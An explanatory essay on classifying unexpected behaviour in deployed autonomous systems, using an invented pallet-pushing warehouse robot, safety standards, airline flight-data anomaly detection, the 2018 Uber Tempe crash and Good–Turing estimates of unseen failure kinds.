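# How to judge unexpected behaviour in deployed autonomous systems

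## What has to be decided when a system does something unexpected

Autonomous systems are machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world with little or no moment-to-moment human direction. They include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, inspection drones and much automated industrial equipment. Before release, engineers analyse what such a machine might do wrong and test it in the situations they can think of. After release, operators monitor it for a fixed set of events, typically collisions, emergency stops and lost connections. Occasionally a machine does something that its engineers did not predict and its operators are not monitoring for. This behaviour may be dangerous, harmless or useful, and the people responsible usually have to decide which while the machine is still operating.

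People judging an unexpected behaviour can reach three main verdicts. The behaviour may be a safety failure, meaning that it creates unacceptable risk, even if it has hurt no one and no part is broken. It may be benign emergence, a by-product of the system's parts interacting with one another or with their surroundings, whose risk people have examined and found acceptable under stated conditions. Or it may reveal an unmodelled capability, something the system can do repeatably that its safety analysis did not account for.

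### The robot that moved pallets

In an invented warehouse, a fleet of wheeled robots carries goods from storage racks to packing stations. Under the specification, a robot that meets a blocked lane must stop, look for another route and, if it finds none, call a member of staff. A supervisor looking through camera footage for something else sees a robot approach a pallet that stands ten centimetres over the lane marking, which is too little for the software to class the lane as blocked. The robot slows, presses against the pallet's corner, slides it back over the line and drives on. The supervisor searches footage from the previous fortnight and finds eleven more cases. None of them set off an alarm, because the robots never pushed hard enough for the bumper to register a collision.

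The footage alone is not enough to judge the pushing. If some of the pallets carry tall stacks of drums and one of them ended up across a fire exit, the pushing is a safety failure even though nobody was hurt. Suppose instead that the pallets are empty, the aisle is closed to people, and engineers trace the pushing to two ordinary settings: a route planner that heavily penalizes waiting and a bumper that ignores light contact. Neither setting is an instruction to move things. With limits on weight, speed and place, the operator might reasonably call the result benign emergence.

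Suppose trials show that a robot can move a 400-kilogram pallet whenever its wheels grip. The safety analysis treated objects on the floor as fixed, and staff have been using loaded pallets to close off aisles during maintenance. The robot has an unmodelled capability, and every precaution that relies on a pallet staying in place needs review.

These verdicts are answers to different questions. "Safety failure" concerns whether the risk is acceptable, and "unmodelled capability" concerns whether the safety analysis allowed for what the machine can do. "Benign emergence" combines a finding about how the behaviour arose with a finding about its risk, so it is the easiest verdict to reach too soon. An engineer who has traced the pushing to the interaction between planner and bumper has explained it, but still has to determine whether it is safe.

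One behaviour can deserve several labels. A robot might shove a heavy pallet onto a walkway through an interaction nobody designed, with a force nobody analysed. The push is then emergent behaviour, an unmodelled capability and a safety failure. Only "benign" and "safety failure" exclude each other, and only under the same conditions. The same push may be acceptable in a closed aisle and unacceptable beside a walkway, so a verdict is of little use unless it states the conditions it applies to.

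Investigators may also lack the evidence for any verdict. They should then record "undetermined" and write down what would settle the matter. *An exploration-based taxonomy for emergent behavior analysis in simulations* (2007) deals with emergent behaviours "of unknown validity", which need an explanation before anyone can separate valid results from design or coding errors. A fleet of robots, unlike a simulation, keeps moving pallets while investigators look for the explanation, so "undetermined" must stay provisional. It must not be changed to "benign" because some weeks have passed without an injury. The verdict can also apply to only part of an incident. If a pallet blocks a fire exit, the operator can record a safety failure that day and leave the cause undetermined.

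### Hazard, harm and the safety case

Safety engineers use several everyday words in a narrow sense. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in three standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that work as built but not well enough, and UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles as whole systems. In ISO 26262, harm means physical injury or damage to people, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. UL 4600 uses the wider term "loss", which also includes damage to property and the environment. In the warehouse, a heavy pallet sliding towards a walkway is a hazard and a crushed foot is harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, such as a pallet stopping a few inches from someone's foot.

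The operational design domain, or ODD, is the conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which the designers intend the system to work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Both are relevant to the pallets. If the robots' ODD specifies clear lanes, a pallet over the line puts the robot outside it, and investigators should ask why the robot kept going. A forklift driver would notice the change and stop. As Koopman and Widen point out, an autonomous system has no person aboard to do this, so it must detect its own limits and stay within them. That is particularly hard for a machine-learning system when its training never identified the relevant feature, such as yellow tape around an emergency scene, as meaningful.

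### Whether "emergent" means more than "unforeseen"

Engineers often describe behaviour like the pallet-pushing as emergent, and the word can be mistaken for an explanation. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère made this complaint about artificial life research in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999). Researchers in that field build simulated or robotic creatures from simple rules, and some of them habitually claimed emergence whenever an experiment surprised them. The paper proposed a test with three conditions, on design, observation and surprise. A designer must have built the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1. An observer who fully knows that design must describe the running system's overall behaviour in a different language, L2. Finally, the causal link between those interactions and that behaviour must be non-obvious to the observer,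 who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test for emergence. It turns left on black and right on white, and flips the colour of each cell it lands on. After thousands of moves it begins to lay down a repeating strip, called a "highway", that extends indefinitely. The highway isn't written into the rules, and people who know the rules still find it surprising. Steels described a robot with one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, which together make it travel alongside walls. He called this behaviour emergent because neither routine specifies a constant distance from a wall. Ronald and colleagues argued that it fails the test because anyone who knows the two routines can readily work out the result.

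The pallet-pushing resembles the wall-following. An engineer who knows about the penalty for waiting and the tolerant bumper can deduce it in a minute, so it fails the test. The supervisor's astonishment does not count because the supervisor did not know the design. Ronald and colleagues accept that such diagnoses depend on the observer's sophistication. They write that simulated flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer is, because its wide use in computer graphics has removed the surprise. This dependence on the observer does little harm in a test meant to clarify a research field's vocabulary. It would be a serious defect in a safety investigation, because explaining the behaviour does not make the pallet any less dangerous.

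*Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge* (Ferris, 2017) argues that defining emergence as the unexpected gives it a "creeping boundary". The first system to show an effect would display emergence, but the second would not, because its builder should by then have expected the effect. Ferris instead counts as emergent any characteristic that arises from assembling elements into a system and that none of the elements shows alone. Whether a characteristic meets this definition doesn't depend on whether it is good or bad, or on what anyone knows. The definition is broad enough to include a robot's ability to deliver a parcel, since neither its wheels nor its software can deliver anything separately.

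The usual reference on emergent behaviour in computer systems is Mogul's 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Mogul described emergent behaviour as behaviour not easily predicted from that of the components, and called for research into the unwanted kind, "emergent misbehavior". One of his examples is Ethernet capture, in which one computer keeps hold of a shared line while the others wait longer and longer before trying again, although all of them follow the protocol. In *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of student comments from a course at Brown University, Gomez (2009) was not convinced that emergent misbehaviour differs from an ordinary bug. Gomez argued that a software author, unlike ants or car drivers, generally has a view of the whole, so an author who fails to predict the outcome has simply built a faulty system. In the same thread, James Tavares expected fewer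 behaviours to count as emergent as programmers learned from experience. Mogul had already warned against this move from explaining a behaviour to denying that it is emergent.

The computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International largely agrees with the students' view. In his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he asks "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers that it is probably the latter. He attributes all such misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements people will turn out to care about, of the full behaviour of each component, or of the interactions among them. He still thinks it may help to treat these failures as different in kind in sufficiently complicated settings.

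The students' objection succeeds against any definition of "emergent" that rests on surprise. It is weaker against Ferris's definition, which concerns where a behaviour comes from, because investigators can check that. If the pushing stops when they either lower the penalty for waiting or make the bumper more sensitive, leaving the other setting unchanged each time, then it depends on both settings, and testing the planner or the bumper alone would not have revealed it. The operator can use this result when deciding how to test the next version. Emergent behaviour can also be foreseen, as with the longer stopping distance of a loaded robot, while a sign error in the steering code is unforeseen but not emergent.

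The interacting parts can be in different machines. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe how one machine can influence another by changing the physical environment, which the other later senses. They call this influence a hidden channel when the acting machine has no information about it and the designers have not modelled it, and they warn that hidden channels can close causal loops. For example, a pallet can become a hidden channel between two robots. One robot pushes it out of its own lane and into the next, and the second pushes it back at a slightly different angle. By the end of a busy shift, the pallet is somewhere that neither robot's route would explain, and nobody would discover why by watching only one of them.

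### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that come from incomplete requirements or a system's technical limits, rather than from malfunctions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the standard's four numbered areas, which sort driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The standard applies to road vehicles, but the same scheme can be used for a warehouse with little difficulty.

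| Area | Kind of scenario | A warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pallet blocks the lane completely; the robot stops and takes another route |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A person steps out from behind a rack into the robot's path |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The robot pushes a pallet towards someone crouching behind it, and nobody yet knows that it pushes pallets |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The robot pushes an empty pallet in a closed aisle, and nobody yet knows that it does so |

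The scheme sorts scenarios, and the same behaviour can occur in many of them. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) quotes the standard's definition of hazardous scenarios as those "causing hazardous behavior". The pallet-pushing therefore appears in two rows of the table, as it did before the supervisor saw any footage.

Once an unexpected behaviour is discovered, the scenario that produced it moves into the known half. If the behaviour is judged a safety failure, the scenario goes into area 2, where engineers have to reduce its risk; if it is judged benign emergence, the scenario goes into area 1. There is no separate area for behaviour that has been noticed but not yet assessed. The cautious course is to treat it as area 2 until there is evidence for reclassifying it.

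An unmodelled capability concerns the machine rather than a particular scenario, so it does not belong in any one area. However, it casts doubt on how scenarios were sorted earlier. An aisle closed off with a loaded pallet was in area 1 for as long as everyone assumed that robots could not move pallets. Once trials show that they can, that scenario belongs in area 2. This is a good reason to look for unmodelled capabilities separately, even when the incident that revealed one was trivial.

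SOTIF work aims to shrink areas 2 and 3, but the standard gives no way to measure the size of area 3. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that it lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no method or metric for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough hazardous scenarios before release. If hazards follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds that are each very rare, a fleet will keep encountering new ones for years. UL 4600 therefore requires field monitoring with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds.

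A good deal of unexpected behaviour belongs in area 4, which gets less attention. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) compare two imaginary office machines. The first is a mail cart that follows lines painted on the floor. Its engineer can predict its route from the layout, so any surprise means something is wrong. The second collects litter at night, using a control program that its designer produced by simulated evolution. It picks up 72% of the litter it finds, and the client is delighted. The machine is working as intended, although its designer cannot fully explain its odd trajectories. A ban on surprises would rule out the method that made it work. Ronald and Sipper instead ask for extremely rigorous testing, because engineers have no well-understood theory of the limits within which they can trust the machine.

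If the robot that pushed the pallet is designed to follow fixed lines, the push is a departure from its design and probably a fault. If it has a learned route planner, it was bound to take some paths that nobody drew, so a new path is weak evidence of danger. The investigators learn more from how the push affects people, loads and exits.

### Unsafe with nothing broken

The University of York's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* divides deviations into those due to random failures, such as a component that degrades, and those due to systematic failures, such as design errors. In both cases, the system departs from a required behaviour. The pallet-pushing robot may not have departed from any requirement. Its specification covers blocked lanes, but the lane did not count as blocked under the software's criteria, and nobody wrote a requirement about pallets that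 stick out a little.

Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified its parts and their combination. One is that nobody thought of a requirement. Engineers prove that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it fails because it lacks a property S. That property may be hard to anticipate because it makes sense only when describing the whole system. One such property is "pallets stay where people put them", which would be meaningless in a specification for a bumper.

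The other cause is an interaction nobody thought of. Suppose the engineers verified that the planner and obstacle detector together keep the robot clear of pallets, and that the planner and order scheduler together get goods out on time. They may never have checked all three together. In busy hours the scheduler penalises waiting more heavily, the planner chooses tighter paths, and the robot brushes against pallets even though every component meets its own specification. Rushby writes A‖B for two components running together and ⊢ for "has the property". In this notation, A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q both hold, but A‖B‖C ⊢ P does not. He gives this as the reason American aviation regulators certify only complete aircraft and engines.

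Physical structures can fail in the same way. London's Millennium Footbridge closed after its designers failed to anticipate the sideways forces that walking crowds produce (Kaloudi and Li, *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*). A system can also be unsafe because it follows its program exactly. Koopman and Widen mention a driving automation system whose developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which broke traffic law and led to a recall. Regulators faced a related problem when robotaxis drove past stopped school buses.

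### When avoiding a crash is not enough

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that this definition is too narrow for vehicles without a human driver. Their leading example comes from San Francisco. A robotaxi that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is to avoid a crash, but stopped robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents involving various kinds of robotaxi interference, and the fire department later counted 74. None of them definitively resulted in harm to a person.

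A stationary robotaxi that delays a fire engine plainly puts somebody at risk, but neither the main safety standards nor usual industry practice covers the case well. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and a car that stops as its designers intended has not malfunctioned. It defines harm as injury to people, and nobody could point to an injury here. In practice, engineers usually assess hazards one at a time and regard the vehicle as safe once none of them presents an unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 does not require a malfunction, but on Koopman and Widen's reading it still rests on a general assumption that losses will mostly come from crashes.

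Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints that the people affected by a system help to choose. One constraint would normally be the absence of unreasonable risk. Another might require a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the on-board software estimates. They also widen "loss" to include harmful side effects on society, and "risk" to include patterns of loss as well as single events. These changes matter most when a total hides how harm is distributed. They give the example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which many people would still find unacceptable even though net risk has fallen.

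Defenders of the older wording can fairly reply that ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", a phrase broad enough to cover a delayed fire engine. Koopman and Widen answer that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to read a definition in the way that costs them least, so a standard should state the wider meaning outright. They give no evidence of how companies have read the phrase, but their argument is plausible, and the San Francisco incidents are examples of what the narrow reading would miss.

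Identifying the constraints is a harder problem. A developer could easily have left fire crews off a list of people affected by robotaxis, since they were neither passengers nor customers of the companies. Koopman and Widen concede that designers cannot assess every such risk in advance, and they offer their definitions as the start of a discussion. People often first notice a missing constraint when a system behaves unexpectedly. In the warehouse, a robot has slid a pallet across a fire exit, but nobody has been injured and no component has malfunctioned. The operator may have nothing to report under the narrow definitions, but under the wider ones there is a safety failure as soon as the pallet blocks the exit.

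## What a fixed list of monitored events leaves out, and how to estimate the gap

The warehouse robots pushed pallets for at least a fortnight before anyone noticed. Their operator was monitoring them, but only for a fixed list of events that did not include pallets being moved. Airlines monitor their aircraft for listed events too. They also keep detailed recordings of ordinary flights, and researchers have searched these recordings by other methods to find what the list missed.

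### Exceedance monitoring in airlines

An airliner typically records more than 300 different measurements during a flight, including altitude, airspeed and thrust, and some modern aircraft record about 2,000. Afterwards, the airline's software searches the recording for exceedances, which are events where a chosen measurement crossed a preset limit. Safety specialists choose the measurements and limits, largely from the procedures pilots are supposed to follow. For example, they might set limits for the aircraft's pitch at take-off and its speed 1,000 feet above the runway on approach.

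In the United States these programmes are voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines on how to run them in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which is still active. The FAA defines event levels as limits that sort deviations into "two or more" categories of severity. Whoever sets these levels has to consider federal regulations, the aircraft's limitations and company policy. Airlines normally use three: Level 1 for minor departures from the target, Level 2 for moderate ones and Level 3 for the most severe.

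The levels matter because the lowest one catches so many landings. *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2012) reports figures for 25,519 landings by one airline. Of these, 18,888 had at least one Level 1 event, 3,581 had a Level 2 event and 729, or just under 3%, had a Level 3 event. Investigating every Level 1 event would mean investigating about three landings in four, so in practice an airline's concern starts at Level 2.

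The method works well for problems that somebody has foreseen. An analyst who sees the entry "tail strike risk at landing" knows what might have gone wrong and which seconds of the recording to check. But the airline learns only about the problems its specialists thought to include.

### Four ways to miss an event

The simplest gap is a missing category. The warehouse operator's list covered collisions, emergency stops and lost connections, and adjusting those entries would not have made it record where the pallets were going.

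The software can also log an event in the wrong category. Suppose the robots' wheels slip slightly as they push, and the software logs each push as "wheel slip" and sends it to the maintenance team. The operator then has a complete record of the pushing, but nobody responsible for safety will read it.

Badly set limits can also cause events to be missed. The bumper sensed the pallets, but the contact was too light to count as a collision. Lowering the limit would catch the pushes, but it would also trigger an alarm for every brush against a plastic door curtain, and staff who receive hundreds of such alarms will soon stop reading them. A limit on one measurement can also miss a dangerous combination of several that are each only slightly off.

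Finally, a pattern may be visible only across a fleet. If forty robots each move a pallet two centimetres towards the same fire exit, they may block it by evening. No single move would be worth reporting, and an analyst who reviews the robots one at a time will find nothing wrong.

These gaps need different repairs, and an operator can easily make the wrong one. The pallet-pushing looks like a problem with the bumper's limit, and a more sensitive bumper would have raised an alarm. But the operator would still not be measuring where pallets end up, and would miss a robot that dragged one by a loose strap.

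### What two algorithms found in the same landings

Das and colleagues studied what an exceedance system misses. They took the 25,519 landings, all at one European airport and by one type of aircraft, and kept only the last six nautical miles before touchdown. They then ran two algorithms that had no list of dangerous events, one from MIT and one from NASA, and compared the flights these flagged with the 729 that had Level 3 exceedances. Newer methods have been developed since 2012, but the comparison is still useful because it shows how much the results of a fixed list and a search for unusual flights differ on the same data.

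The MIT algorithm, ClusterAD, lines up all the landings by the moment of touchdown. It takes each landing's measurements at every point of the approach and uses them as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Similar landings lie close together and form clusters, and a landing far from every cluster is anomalous. The method can cope with several normal ways of landing, since each forms its own cluster. But it treats switch settings as ordinary numbers, so it is insensitive to the order in which pilots operate the switches.

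NASA designed its algorithm, MKAD, to take that order into account. MKAD gives each pair of flights one score for how similar their continuous measurements are and another for how similar their sequences of switch changes are. The second score is based on the longest series of steps the two sequences have in common. MKAD then takes a weighted average of the scores. A standard machine-learning method, the one-class support vector machine, uses the result to draw a boundary around most of the flights and treats the flights outside it as anomalous.

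With either algorithm, the user decides in advance roughly how many flights to flag, by asking for the oddest 1%, 3%, 5% or 10%, so the number flagged does not show how many landings were strange. The useful figure is the number of flagged flights that also had a Level 3 exceedance, which the table compares with the number expected if each algorithm had picked its flights at random.

| Setting | ClusterAD: flagged | Also Level 3 | Expected by chance | MKAD: flagged | Also Level 3 | Expected by chance |
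|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 39 | 8 | 203 | 12 | 6 |
| 3% | 753 | 93 | 22 | 704 | 31 | 20 |
| 5% | 1,271 | 143 | 36 | 1,206 | 53 | 34 |
| 10% | 2,539 | 220 | 73 | 2,483 | 86 | 71 |

At the 5% setting, ClusterAD picked out 143 of the 729 flights, about a fifth, or four times what chance would give. MKAD picked out 53, one and a half times chance, and at 10% it did barely better than chance. The two algorithms agreed more with each other, picking out 355 of the same flights at 5%, against about 60 expected by chance.

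The small overlap shows that the methods detect different things. Most of what the algorithms flagged was only a statistical anomaly, a record that differs from most others whether or not it matters for safety, so the result does not show that the airline had missed more than a thousand dangerous landings. Some of the flagged flights were just corrupted data, with a sensor reading missing or off by a constant amount, and ClusterAD was especially prone to flagging these. At the 10% setting, more than half of the flights MKAD flagged were visual landings, which made up only 12% of the total. Visual landings are routine, though pilots have more freedom in how they fly them than in instrument landings.

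Somebody has to look at the flights to find operationally significant anomalies, meaning those that matter for safety or performance. Das and colleagues reviewed a selection with experts, and the most instructive was a landing that both algorithms flagged at every setting. The pilots had approached unusually fast, with high power until three nautical miles from touchdown. No single measurement crossed a serious limit, so the airline's system logged five Level 1 events and nothing more serious, and treated the flight as normal. The reviewing expert thought the crew might have lost track of the aircraft's energy, and that an aircraft approaching this way could run off a shorter runway.

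In another case, the airline's system flagged a flight for its touchdown speed and flap setting but missed the problem with how it landed. The aircraft landed automatically in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile, using one autopilot where the procedures required two. If that autopilot had failed near the ground, the crew could have lost the automatic landing when they most needed it. MKAD flagged the flight because of the autopilots. Only two flights in the set had landed this way.

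The algorithms also missed a landing with a high pitch rate, which risked a tail strike on the runway. Only exceedance monitoring identified it, because the researchers had not included pitch rate in the measurements they gave the algorithms. A method that needs no list of events can therefore still miss problems that its list of inputs doesn't cover. The algorithms are also liable to miss any mistake that enough pilots make, because they flag only rare behaviour. Das and colleagues give the example of holding the nose up for too long after the main wheels touch down, which is fairly common but risks a hard impact on the nosewheel. A warehouse fleet in which every robot pushes pallets would present the same difficulty.

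Li (2013), in *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data*, extended the work with an expert review of anomalies from a second set of 10,528 flights. Li concluded that clustering could reveal operationally significant anomalies that existing methods could not detect. The procedure needed experts because the algorithm could only flag flights for them to judge.

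Fixed limits have performed better in more recent studies. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), from the University of Malta, examined 674 landings by a single aircraft at Detroit, 25 of which experts confirmed as anomalous. The traditional rules for a stable approach caught 22 of the 25 with no false alarms. DBSCAN, the clustering technique inside ClusterAD, caught 21 but raised 34 false alarms, while a newer hybrid method caught all 25 with one false alarm. A follow-up on the same flights, *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), tested neural networks. The best caught 24, two more than the rules, and the weakest caught 20, two fewer.

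Two features of the Malta work make the rules look better than they might elsewhere. Most of the 25 anomalies were unstable approaches or late preparations for landing, which the rules describe, so a score of 22 mainly shows that the rules catch the problems their writers had in mind. The experts also considered only the 115 flights that at least one method had flagged. They reviewed the 46 highest-scoring flights and presumed the other 69 were normal. A dangerous landing among the remaining 559 flights would not have affected any method's score.

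### The Tempe crash and a fixed set of object classes

A driverless car has another kind of fixed list, the classes its software uses to sort the objects around it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her. The software could class an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it predicted the object's movements partly from a goal attached to the class. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally to continue along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

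| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
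| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time and the software tracked her until the impact. But each time the software changed her class, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough, because Uber's engineers had given pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing only from the movement it had observed since the last change of class.

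Several other decisions contributed to her death, so a better set of classes would have removed only one of the causes. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and Uber's software delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The operator in the driving seat was streaming a television programme on a phone, and the NTSB criticised Uber for rarely checking what its operators were doing.

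The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, so an operator who monitored for faults would have had nothing to investigate. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered this, but the software's design did not allow for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere.

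Uber might have found the weakness earlier by counting how often an object changed class within a few seconds. This count would have drawn attention to objects that did not fit the classes, even if nobody had anticipated a woman with a bicycle.

### Counting surprises

Any list of monitored events will leave something out, however carefully an operator extends it. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman, the engineer who proposed the wider definition of safety with Widen, suggests a way to estimate how much. Software developers have long used the number of bugs found each week to judge how many remain. Koopman applies the same reasoning to "surprises", which are events that reveal a gap in the requirements or in the operational design domain (ODD). The surprise rate is the number of these events per hour or mile of operation.

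Ordinary bugs don't count towards the surprise rate. If a robot turns left because a programmer typed the wrong sign, the engineers knew what they wanted and failed to build it. The pallet-pushing counts because nobody had considered what a robot should do about a pallet that sticks out a little. Companies often report human takeovers of a test vehicle, but someone has to examine each one before counting it, to find out whether it exposed a situation nobody had considered or just a mistake in the code.

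A falling surprise rate suggests that the system is maturing. A rising rate may mean that the system has become worse at handling the unfamiliar, or that its surroundings have changed, in which case the ODD needs revising. Koopman adds that this holds only if people are looking for surprises. If an operator stops investigating near misses and odd but apparently harmless behaviour, the surprise rate will fall to zero without the robots becoming any safer.

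Even a period with no surprises gives limited reassurance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that ISO 21448 uses in an example about unnecessary emergency braking. Showing that events occur at a rate below A requires −ln(α)/A hours or miles without an event. Here α is the chance of wrongly accepting a system whose rate is higher. For a surprise rate below one per 10,000 hours and α of 5%, the warehouse operator would need about 30,000 hours without a surprise. The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one event does not make another more likely.

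### Estimating how many surprises will be new

The surprise rate treats all surprises alike, but the tenth instance of a known problem is much less worrying than the first instance of a new one, because the operator has probably taken precautions against the known problem. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians developed for unseen species, gives the approximate chance that the next surprise will be of a kind nobody has recorded. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises observed.

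If any one surprise on record had arrived last, it would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The proportion of recorded surprises whose kind was seen only once is therefore a fair guide to the chance that the next surprise will be new.

Algebra also supports the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose each surprise has probability p of being of a particular kind. The chance that this kind is absent from n independent surprises is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share belonging to unseen kinds is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only in the exponent, which hardly matters when n is large, and the calculation doesn't assume anything about how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

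Suppose the warehouse operator has recorded 200 surprises in 500,000 robot-hours, a rate of 4 per 10,000 hours. Analysts sort them into 60 kinds, 30 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 30 divided by 200, or 15%. Multiplying this by the surprise rate gives 0.6 new kinds per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 20 hours a day would produce a new kind of surprise about every eight days, and the operator would have to investigate each one without a precedent.

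With only 200 observations, chance could shift the 15% by several percentage points in either direction. The estimate also doesn't determine how many kinds remain, because the missing 15% could belong to ten fairly rare kinds or to a thousand extremely rare ones.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the same estimate to the data used to train and test machine-learning systems. They extend it to situations seen fewer than some chosen number of times, because a single example is seldom enough to learn from. For wearable sensors that recognise human activities, with situations divided finely enough to resemble everyday use, they estimate that situations with fewer than five examples account for about 95% of the probability. A warehouse operator could likewise treat a kind of surprise as understood only after five recorded cases, but should not wait for five before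 acting on a dangerous kind.

### When the estimate misleads

Good–Turing assumes that every surprise is an independent draw from one unchanging mixture of kinds. A working fleet constantly violates this assumption. Koopman (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience. New shelving or a new route planner could introduce kinds of surprise that were impossible when the count began. The operator can start a separate count for each software release, but each count will then have fewer observations.

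Repairs also change the mixture of surprises. Suppose ten common kinds account for 120 of the 200 surprises, and engineers eliminate them all. That leaves 80 surprises on the old record, 30 of them of kinds seen once, so the chance that the next surprise is new rises from 15% to 37.5%. The percentage looks worse even though the fleet has improved. The surprise rate has fallen from 4 to 1.6 per 10,000 hours, but the rate of new kinds is still 0.6 per 10,000 hours (37.5% of 1.6). This is because the rate of new kinds is the number of kinds seen once divided by the hours of operation, and fixing familiar problems changes neither. The rate of new kinds is therefore better to track than the percentage, provided the repairs do not create new problems.

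Bursts of related events distort the percentage in the opposite direction. A leaking roof might cause 40 surprises of one kind in an afternoon, which would raise the total but not the number of kinds seen once. One of the activity datasets used by Pal and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. Each five-second stretch of recording overlaps the next by half, so neighbouring observations are far from independent.

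The estimate also depends on how finely situations are divided into kinds. When Pal and colleagues sorted one set of sensor recordings by activity alone, they had 14 kinds of situation. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Merging kinds lowers the estimate, so a coarse classification understates the gap.

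Suppose that 20 of the warehouse's 200 surprises are robots stopping for reflections in shrink-wrapped goods. An analyst who counts these as one kind gets the original 15%. A colleague who sorts them by aisle, and finds eight aisles with a single case each, gets 19%. Neither is wrong, but switching from the first method to the second halfway through the year would make new kinds appear to increase when only the sorting had changed. Analysts should write down the sorting rules before they begin and re-sort old records whenever the rules change. It makes sense to group surprises that the same repair would prevent, though some groupings will have to wait until engineers have found the cause.

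### Many rare causes

The estimate is most useful when surprises have many causes, each very rare, because intuition is a poor guide then. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving. A substantial fraction of the types of event that happen on average once every 100 million miles will be missing from the recordings. If there are many such types, cars in service will frequently encounter one or another of them.

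Suppose there are 1,000 possible causes of trouble, each of which arises on average once per 100 million miles. Together they produce a surprise about every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the developer will have met about 630 of them and missed about 370. Even if engineers fix every cause they have met perfectly, the remaining 370 will still produce a surprise about every 270,000 miles, so surprises will have become less than three times rarer. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns of this difficulty, in which a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The developer could at least have foreseen the problem from the Good–Turing estimate, since about 370 of the causes would have appeared exactly once.

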